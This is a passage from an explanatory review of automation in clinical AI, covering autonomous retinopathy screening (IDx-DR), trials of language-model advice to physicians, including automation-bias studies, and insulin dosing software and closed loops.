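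An almost identical version had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the stricter reference standard and to photographs taken by beginners. In the laboratory test, the experts judged the same pictures as the software, so it was not penalized for missing disease outside the frame. As with definitions of sepsis, the choice of standard can change a product's apparent accuracy by ten points.

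The results are less informative about the 73 people who completed the procedures but whom the researchers could not analyse. Nearly half of them had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of those analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of the two percentages suggests the gap is larger than chance would explain. The software may not have caused the gap, because the 73 include people without a reference grading as well as people whose images the software rejected. Among the people they could analyse, the researchers found no significant effect of race on accuracy.

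The trial also tested only the software's decisions. Clinic staff never saw its results, so the trial could not show whether patients would attend appointments based on them.

### One thousand patients

Among the 500 analysed participants whom the researchers had not recruited for poor blood sugar control, 97 had more than mild retinopathy, or 19.4%. If 1,000 patients with that prevalence take the test, and the disease is equally common among those with unusable photographs, the trial's estimates give these numbers:

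| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 162 | 72 | 234 |
| Told to return in a year | 24 | 703 | 727 |
| No result | 8 | 31 | 39 |
| Total | 194 | 806 | 1,000 |

The software misses 24 people with the disease and refers 72 who don't have it. A negative result still lowers a patient's chance of having the disease from 19.4% to 3.3%. At Michigan Medicine, by contrast, the absence of a sepsis alert hardly changed a patient's risk of sepsis.

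Most of the 24 would probably have less advanced disease. In the trial, the software missed 25 people, only one of whom had sight-threatening disease according to the photographs. When OCT scans were also used to identify sight-threatening disease, the software had missed four of 51 cases. It detected all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most severe form.

The 72 unnecessary referrals take time and cause worry but pose little danger to patients, since a specialist examines each patient before any treatment starts. People with diabetes should have regular eye examinations in any case.

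Whether 24 missed cases is a good result depends on what would have happened without the software. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three older studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by examining the eye directly. If half of the 194 people with the disease went to eye doctors who performed as well as those in the best study, the doctors would find 71 cases, compared with the 162 that the software refers.

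But the 162 still have to see a specialist. If only half of them go, specialists will see 81, hardly more than the 71 found without any software. People who have just tested positive may well be more likely to go than people whose doctor only advises a check-up, but most of the gain from better detection still depends on the specialist visit, the last stage, which the software does not automate.

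### Why the FDA accepted autonomy

IDx-DR reached the market through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no suitable predecessor. The FDA received the request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the decision, which set tight limits on the device.

The software only has to determine whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, a distinction doctors already use to choose the next step. Guidelines recommend annual checks for people with no or mild retinopathy, and evaluation for possible treatment for everyone with more severe retinopathy. The software does not have to diagnose other conditions or choose a treatment.

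The product's inputs are also narrow, because it is authorised only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for photographs from one model of camera. A clinic that uses it as directed therefore works under conditions close to those of the trial, and few hospitals could say the same of a sepsis model. Before authorisation, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of them the result was the same every time, and for the other it differed once.

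An established severity scale also mattered. Experts had used it in major eye studies for years, so the FDA and the company could agree in advance on what counted as a correct answer. Many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, and the agency counted increased access to screening in primary care among the main benefits. In breast screening, by contrast, software reading alone would replace the one or two trained readers who already examine each woman's mammograms.

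Finally, retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and the FDA reasoned that later screenings would offer more chances to find a case the software had missed. Later screenings help mainly when the disease has worsened, because it is then easier to detect. In the trial, the software caught everyone at level 43 or above, only a little beyond the level at which referral begins. If the disease has not changed, the software will probably miss it again next year, since the repeat tests suggest that the software gives nearly the same answer each time it tests the same eye. Sepsis allows no such second chance, because a patient can die within days.

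The FDA named three risks in its classification order and decision. A false positive could lead to unnecessary procedures, a false negative could delay evaluation or treatment, and an operator could supply images that do not meet the specifications. The FDA considered false negatives the main risk. To address these risks, it required clinical testing, a training programme, tests of how well users perform after training, and a plan for judging when a software change is large enough to need a new submission.

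The label also has to warn that the test covers no other disease, whereas a specialist looking into the eye might notice other problems. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five of them. It was not meant to find glaucoma, so by its own standard it made no error in the other six cases. But a patient who hears that his eye test was negative may conclude that his eyes are healthy and skip the examination that would have found glaucoma. That would be an omission error, even though no clinician had looked at the image and deferred to the software.

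### Use outside the trial

It is easier to establish whether more people get screened than whether fewer lose their sight. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Such a high figure is plausible because patients can have the test during a visit they are already making, without booking another appointment or travelling to it. The figure does not measure whether patients saw a specialist after a positive result. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults, so the finding does not transfer directly to the patients for whom the device is authorised.

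The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The company's figure counts clinics, not patients, so a clinic that rarely uses its camera counts as much as one that uses it daily. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* cites the practical advantage that the software sends its result straight to the patient's electronic record.

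The same paper describes an alternative in which clinics take the same kind of photographs and send them to human readers elsewhere. This has raised examination rates with varying success. Because it also brings screening into primary care, wider access does not by itself require a machine to make the decision. The software adds a result before the patient leaves, while the doctor can still discuss it with them.

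Removing the reader also removes a source of feedback, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes. When the software refers a healthy patient, the specialist will discover the mistake. When it clears a patient with retinopathy, nobody looks at the photographs, so the mistake stays hidden. If the software's sensitivity fell after an update or in a new group of patients, a clinic could go on using it without noticing. It would help to have human readers check a small sample of the negative results. At the prevalence in the example above, they would find about three missed cases in every 100 negative results, so a useful estimate would take many hundreds of photographs.

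Evidence for rival products is growing, though much of it comes from their makers. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of 95.7% for retinopathy needing referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, earlier ran a version of it on stored photographs from 101,710 visits to 404 US primary care clinics. These studies are far larger than the IDx-DR trial and include ordinary patients and photographs. But the English figure does not prove that EyeArt is more accurate than IDx-DR, because IDx-DR's sensitivity fell by about ten points when it was tested against wider photographs and a stricter standard, and that drop is larger than the difference between the two products.

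Newer systems are smaller and easier to install. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes LumineticsGo, from the developer of IDx-DR, which uses a cheaper handheld camera. The camera takes one picture per eye instead of two, and its pictures have less contrast and show less of the retina. Because the old system's accuracy might not carry over, the developer funded a new study at eight US primary care practices in 2023. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, compared another product, AEYE-DS, with expert readers in three prospective studies of more than 1,200 patients. Several of those researchers work for its maker. A head-to-head trial with the same patients and reference standard would better guide a clinic choosing between these products.

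### The developer's liability

If the software misses a patient's retinopathy and recommends rescreening in a year, his family doctor has made no diagnosis to criticise, because she did not read the photographs and probably couldn't have. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR assumes contractual liability in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

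There is a good argument for making the developer responsible for the software's errors. The developer chose the threshold that determines how many cases the software misses, and it can improve or withdraw the software, which the clinic cannot. Doctors would also have good reason to avoid the product if they had to answer for errors in decisions they cannot check.

The promise is limited because it concerns the device's performance, and a patient can lose his sight for other reasons. Staff might use the wrong camera, test someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, or fail to arrange a referral after a positive result. The label makes physicians responsible for reviewing the results and advising patients about referral. A developer is unlikely to agree to pay for mistakes in those steps, although exactly who pays for what depends on the contract.

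The software can miss cases even when it works as described. With a sensitivity of 87.2%, it can be expected to miss about 24 people in the example above. A contract might make the developer liable for all 24, or only for failing to reach the stated accuracy, which no single missed patient would prove. The second kind of contract would protect clinicians much less than the phrase "the developer accepts liability" suggests. A contract between a company and a clinic also settles only which of them bears a cost, and does not by itself decide what a court would award the patient.

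### Medicare payment

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Its payments matter for this test because almost one in three Americans over 65 has diabetes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, bases its rates mainly on the material resources a service uses, which for the eye test include the camera and the operator's time. This method has no obvious way to price the algorithm, which reads the image in place of a specialist but costs little to run for each additional patient.

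*CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*, from Becker's, reports that on 2 July 2026 CMS proposed a category called Software as a Medical Service. It would cover clinical software that uses algorithms to analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. IDx-DR fits this description, but so would much advisory software. The category therefore covers both information analysis and decision selection, whether or not a clinician has to check the output.

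The proposal, described in *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (Auble, 2026), came in the annual rule on payments for hospital outpatient care. CMS would place 36 billing codes in the category. It would move 21 of them from the ordinary payment groups, which combine services with similar clinical features and costs, to groups for new technology, at roughly their 2026 rates. Ten codes for software that analyses laboratory results would move to the new-technology groups from the separate fee schedule for laboratory tests. A new label on claims would let CMS track what it pays for and collect data for a permanent payment method.

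Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the measures as interim, following years of patchwork solutions, and notes that CMS promised a fuller plan for the next year. CMS worries about how billing is affected when developers charge hospitals for each use, as some do. It also asked whether to pay less when several pieces of software appear on one claim. The agency has good reason to be careful, because a fee for every analysis rewards a clinic for running the software whether or not the patient sees a specialist.

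The proposal would do less for the family doctor in the example. Medicare pays independent practices under its physician fee schedule, and McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* mentions the new category under that schedule only for laboratory services, which don't include retinal photographs. So the change would mainly affect clinics that bill as part of a hospital, but many of the patients autonomous screening is meant to reach go to independent practices.

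CMS issued the final outpatient rule on 4 November 2026, and most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026) lists key developments in surgery, imaging, drug payments and requirements for hospital-owned departments. The software category is not on the list, so it is unclear whether CMS adopted it as proposed, changed it or dropped it.

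## Language-model advice to doctors

Unlike IDx-DR, which answers one question about one kind of photograph, a large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, replies to whatever a user types. The doctor treating the 71-year-old woman with a cough and a fever could paste in her notes and ask what is wrong. The reply might summarise the findings, rank pneumonia above heart failure, suggest a blood test to tell them apart, and name an antibiotic and a dose. Such a reply would combine information analysis (weighing the findings) with decision selection (choosing the diagnosis and the drug).

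A general language model's role is harder to label than that of a single-purpose device, because it depends on what the doctor asks and can change with the next question. Lyell and colleagues could code a device from its indications for use. Coding a general model by the highest stage it can reach would put almost every such model under decision selection, even if a doctor used it only to shorten a letter. A doctor also can't reliably restrict the model to an earlier stage, because its reply to "which of these findings matter?" may begin with a diagnosis. The level of automation is easier to state. Except for systems that prescribe, a language model that advises a doctor is at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because nothing happens unless the doctor acts.

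### GPT-4 with and without a physician

The best-known trial dates from the end of 2023, when few doctors had much practice with these tools. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases described real patients and had never been released publicly, so they could not have been in the model's training data. All the physicians could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4.

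For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group they came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases three times, and its median score was 92%.

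Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had consulted the model, so lack of use does not explain why the group scored so far below GPT-4 alone. The physicians may have written poor prompts. The researchers had refined theirs in advance, while 29 of the 50 physicians had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. Physicians may also have stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations.

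The scoring may account for some of GPT-4's advantage over physicians working without it. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, no more than a correct set of findings supporting one of the three candidate diagnoses. This scale rewards complete lists, which a model writes in seconds but a physician with under ten minutes per case may not bother to write. The estimated advantage, 16 percentage points after adjustment, is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

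### Newer comparisons

Access to the same model, GPT-4, did help physicians with a different task, answering questions about how to manage patients. The questions in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* covered five patients and often had no single right answer. Of the 92 physicians who took part, those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and sources for each question and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse.

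The published counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The advice helped the doctors a great deal, and far more than in Goh's trial, but they would have been right more often if they had copied it every time.

That lead may shrink with new patients, because the questions came from public collections that could have been in the training data of the underlying model, Llama 4. On open-ended questions from case reports published after Llama 4's training ended, CORA with Llama 4 answered 62.2% correctly. This is not directly comparable with the 87.5% on multiple-choice questions, because free-text answers are harder, but a drop of that size is a reason not to treat 87.5% as the model's accuracy in a clinic.

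*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a wider gap on 150 primary care cases. Doctorina, a clinical AI system, named the reference diagnosis as its first choice in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for physicians. Four general-purpose language models scored between 66.7% and 78.7%. On a looser measure that also accepted the alternatives listed in the reference answer, Doctorina scored 97.3% and the physicians 85.0%, so many of the physicians' mismatches were diagnoses that the reference counted as reasonable. The doctors and models worked separately, so these figures don't show whether a doctor would improve or worsen the system's answers.

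### AI Consult in Nairobi

In practice, an AI tool can also wait until the clinician has made a plan and then look for mistakes in it. Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built one called AI Consult. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider:

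- Green means no concerns, and the officer sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and a bell appears that she can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious safety concern, and she has to acknowledge a pop-up before she can continue.

The tool's reason is information analysis, and the action it suggests is decision selection. But the officer has already made her own choice, and the tool interrupts her only if it detects a serious problem.

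Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that much of the design work went into timing. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The team also had to relax the standard for a complete medical history because red alerts about missing details came too often, as sepsis alerts do.

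Penda randomly chose about half of its officers to receive the tool between January and April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing who had used AI. In the main period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

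Access to the tool did not achieve this by itself. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Managers then coached the officers and showed each one how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, compared with their colleagues' visits. The share of such visits fell from 35–40% to 20%. The main result therefore measures the combined effect of the software and the management campaign. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

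A green tick does not rule out a diagnostic error. The physicians found one in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. Some of these "errors" may be differences of opinion, since two physicians grading the same visit agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance on whether it contained one. Even so, an officer who stops thinking about the diagnosis when the tick appears could miss many errors.

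Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.23), but about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of the researchers and selected the physicians who graded the notes.

Penda's safety reports from those months include two deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer did not have the tool. The software was running in the background and had produced several red alerts that nobody could see. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer had the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but the alerts were unreliable in those early weeks, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

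### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics to work with or without AI Consult and tracked their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

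The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that the decrease appears only after adjustment. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

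As in the earlier study, experts judged the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases.

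The advice was usually sound and the clinicians often handled it badly, which seems to count against relying on clinicians to check it. But the panel worked from the records, while the officers had seen the patients and could have had reasons they did not write down.

### Better notes or better care?

Grading from notes could also overstate the tool's benefit, because a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of Penda's first study, officers with AI Consult were writing a median of 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for those without it.

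*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed around this problem. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patients independently, treated them, and then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, with properly randomised ratings for 491.

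The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read the notes later preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no improvement either, because the feedback led workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary ones for anaemia and urinary infections.

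The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. The workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, although they had been told in training to treat the feedback as possibly flawed.

The workers knew that nobody would be treated according to their plans, so they may have weighed the advice less carefully than in ordinary practice. They also saw many patients whom they would normally have referred to a doctor. Even so, the disagreement between the readers of notes and the physicians who saw the patients makes it harder to rely on Penda's error reductions, because nobody in Nairobi examined the patients a second time.

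### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that, unlike these studies, controlled when the model was wrong. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can and can't do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

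NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a mean score of 84.9% for doctors who received only correct advice and 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

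If the wrong advice affected only the three cases it concerned, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, twice the average over all six. Twenty hours of training evidently did not prevent automation bias, but the trial can't show whether it reduced it, since every participant had the training. The experiment with radiologists reading mammograms had a similar result. No one in either study worked without AI, so the doctors in Pakistan may have scored no worse with partly wrong advice than they would have with none. The advice in the trial was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate, so the trial shows how much harm a wrong answer does but not how often wrong answers occur in practice.

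### Warnings, explanations and first opinions

A warning can recover some of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from assessments by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

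The trial does not separate the effect of the general reminder from that of the rating of each case. The rating seems more likely to have made the difference, because it showed which cases needed a second look. But the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make them too. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from a gap in the medical literature or a common misconception, and models trained on similar text could then give the wrong answer a green light.

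An AI's explanations can improve or worsen a doctor's decisions. CORA shows its sources so that doctors can check them, and Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported the answer. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases where they thought a source supported it, and in 17 of 50 where they did not. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's, and in 2 of 25 where they did not.

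Citations thus protected physicians from wrong answers only when the citations looked unconvincing. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A physician who already found an answer plausible might have read its sources more generously, despite the instruction to judge the two separately. If the effect is real, though, it weakens the idea behind the FDA's fourth criterion, that a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely too much on the recommendation.

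The same study suggests that recording a first opinion is not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. Every physician committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. The health workers in Kano had also written a complete plan before they saw any feedback. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so recording an opinion first may still reduce the effect of wrong advice. Either way, the record shows what the clinician thought unaided, so it is possible to count the errors that the advice caused.

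### A machine takes the history and a physician signs

Google has tested a different division of work, in which the patient talks to the software first. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted the company's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to interview patients without advising them. One part of the system asks about symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down. A second part checks every message and removes any diagnosis or recommendation meant for that patient. A third then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

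A primary care physician later reviews every case. She can read the whole conversation, edit the note and the message, and either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no medical advice until she approves it. Decision-making is therefore at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Information acquisition is much more automated, because the software selects the questions and ends the interview.

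The researchers tested this version, called guardrailed AMIE, in 60 simulated text consultations with actors playing the patients. Two groups of clinicians did the same job under the same restrictions, one made up of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. The software took better histories than either group and proposed better diagnoses and plans. The final decisions on its cases, after physician review, were also better. Physicians reviewed its cases in less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

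Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, because doctors do not normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of constrained interview.

Like any system that automates the early stages, this design can leave the reviewer without information she needs. She can correct a wrong diagnosis if the conversation contains the evidence against it. But if the software never asked about swollen ankles, she has to notice the omission herself in a note that seems complete. One note from the study did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A text interview also cannot reveal a heart murmur.

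### Is the human check worth keeping?

If a model alone is right more often than a doctor who uses it, then on average the doctor's review makes the answer worse and also costs her time. On this argument, health services should hand some tasks to the software completely. Goh's results are the usual evidence for it, but Chanda's allow a more exact account, because they show what happened each time a physician and CORA disagreed. The published counts give this breakdown:

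| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The physicians' judgement prevented 31 errors that accepting CORA's answers would have caused, but it introduced 67 others, a net increase of 36. Nearly all of the 67 occurred because a physician kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one.

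Those totals treat all errors as equal. If the 31 errors that physicians prevented would have been on average more than 2.2 times as harmful as the 67 they caused, the check would still be worth keeping. An exam score doesn't measure harm, because overlooking a melanoma and misnaming a harmless rash each lose one mark. The panel in Kenya judged 11 of 1,000 red alerts to be both unsafe and inappropriate. So few alerts hardly affect an average, but a clinician who recognises one of them may prevent serious harm.

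A reviewer has to be able to tell good advice from bad, however, and the health workers in Kano barely could. Doctors and the software also tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Physicians' first answers were wrong in 48% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, compared with 27% where it was right. Reviewers are therefore least reliable where they are most needed. Replacing the reviewer with a second model would not necessarily help, since two models could be wrong for the same reason.

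A more basic objection is that clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case in these tests. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician for this reason. The 92% measures how well GPT-4 reasons from a good summary, which someone must first produce for a real patient. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate and advised the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart. She had thought he had a cold, but she listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur, which the software could not have heard. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect, and Njeri says she would have missed it without AI Consult.

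The argument for removing the human is therefore most convincing where a machine can collect everything it needs, as with photographs of the retina, and where an independent test has shown how often it is wrong. General diagnosis meets neither condition yet. A clinic could instead have doctors review only the doubtful answers. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians thought at least one source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. But physicians had to read the sources to sort the questions this way, so a clinic would save little of their time unless software could judge the sources as well as they do.

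## Insulin dosing by recommendation and by closed loop

Like a retinal camera, an insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor collects most of the data its software needs. It can also measure the effect of its dosing decisions within an hour, which no system described so far can do.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. If they take too little, their glucose rises and acids called ketones can build up in the blood. This is diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. If they take too much, their glucose falls too low (hypoglycaemia), and they may become confused or pass out. Many wear a pump that infuses insulin under the skin, with a slow background flow (the *basal* rate) and larger doses (*boluses*) for meals and high readings. A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor in the skin, reports the glucose level every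 few minutes.

The software DreaMed Advisor analyses past insulin pump and glucose data and recommends new pump settings, such as a higher basal rate at night. Someone must approve a change before it takes effect, so the software is at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A *closed loop* adjusts insulin delivery directly. Approved systems do so every 5 to 10 minutes, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*.

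### One control cycle

Suppose a man is asleep at 2 a.m. and his sensor reads 200 mg/dL. Most trials count 70 to 180 mg/dL as the target range. Real products use more elaborate formulas, but a simple loop could work like this:

| Step | Calculation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Glucose is 200, up from 196 five minutes ago | Information acquisition |
| Forecast | Over 30 minutes the trend adds 24, and insulin still active from dinner takes away 34, which leaves 190 | Information analysis |
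| Comparison with target | 190 is 80 above the target of 110, and one unit of insulin lowers his glucose by 40, so he needs 2 units | Decision selection |
| Dose limit | The software may add at most 0.3 units per cycle, so it cuts the dose to 0.3 | Decision selection |
| Delivery | The pump infuses 0.3 units | Action implementation |

The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, so the cycle repeats 288 times a day. The loop is at level 7 or 8 because it acts without approval and the man sees what it did only if he looks at the screen.

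The dose limit matters most when the sensor is wrong. If the man's glucose is really 120, giving him 2 units at once would lower it to a dangerous 40, even without counting the insulin from dinner. A dose of 0.3 units would lower it only to 108. But if the sensor stays wrong for half an hour, the loop will have given him the full 2 units in seven small doses. A limit on each dose only delays the overdose, so a safe design also needs a limit on the total amount of active insulin or a way to detect a faulty sensor.

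### What the patient still decides

All the approved loops in *Closed-loop therapy* are *hybrid*, meaning the patient still has to report meals to the system. Most require the amount of carbohydrate, but one, the iLet, requires only notice that a meal is coming. Injected insulin acts slowly, so a dose works better before eating than after glucose has started to rise.

Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, list what users of hybrid loops must handle besides announcing meals: exercise, changes in their insulin sensitivity, and equipment failure. Some people call a system "fully closed loop" if it removes meal announcements but leaves users these other tasks, while others reserve the term for a system that needs no input at all. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that the charity Breakthrough T1D has led a new consensus framework to define what a fully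 closed loop must achieve, whatever technology it uses.

### Machine learning and conventional control

Developers of advisory software emphasize artificial intelligence more than developers of closed loops do. DreaMed calls its product AI-based, although the review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* notes that its algorithm's details are not fully public. The approved loops mostly use three older methods from control engineering. Model predictive control forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and chooses the dose with the best forecast. A proportional-integral-derivative controller bases the dose on how far glucose is from target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Fuzzy logic applies rules to graded categories such as "slightly high".

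Engineers can more easily analyse how such a controller will respond to a given input than how a neural network will. Outsiders often can't do this analysis because, as Lal and colleagues point out, many manufacturers keep their algorithms secret. Machine learning is now being added to closed-loop systems. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026) lists a talk on AIDANET, a University of Virginia system that it describes as AI-driven. Researchers are also training neural networks to recognise meals.

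### Two trials

In 2020 Revital Nimri and colleagues published ADVICE4U, a trial that compared DreaMed Advisor with physicians at specialised academic diabetes centres. It randomised 108 pump users aged 10 to 21 and followed them for six months. Every three weeks, the software adjusted one group's pump settings and the physicians adjusted the other's.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested a hybrid loop called Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They randomly assigned 112 people to use the loop and 56 to manage a pump and sensor themselves. The ADVICE4U figures below come from Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020).

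| | ADVICE4U: software / physicians | Closed-loop trial: loop / self-managed pump |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 / 54 | 112 / 56 |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 50.2% / 51.6% | 71% / 59% |
| Readings or time below 54 mg/dL | 1.3% / 1.0% | 0.29% / 0.35% |
| People or events with severe hypoglycaemia | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

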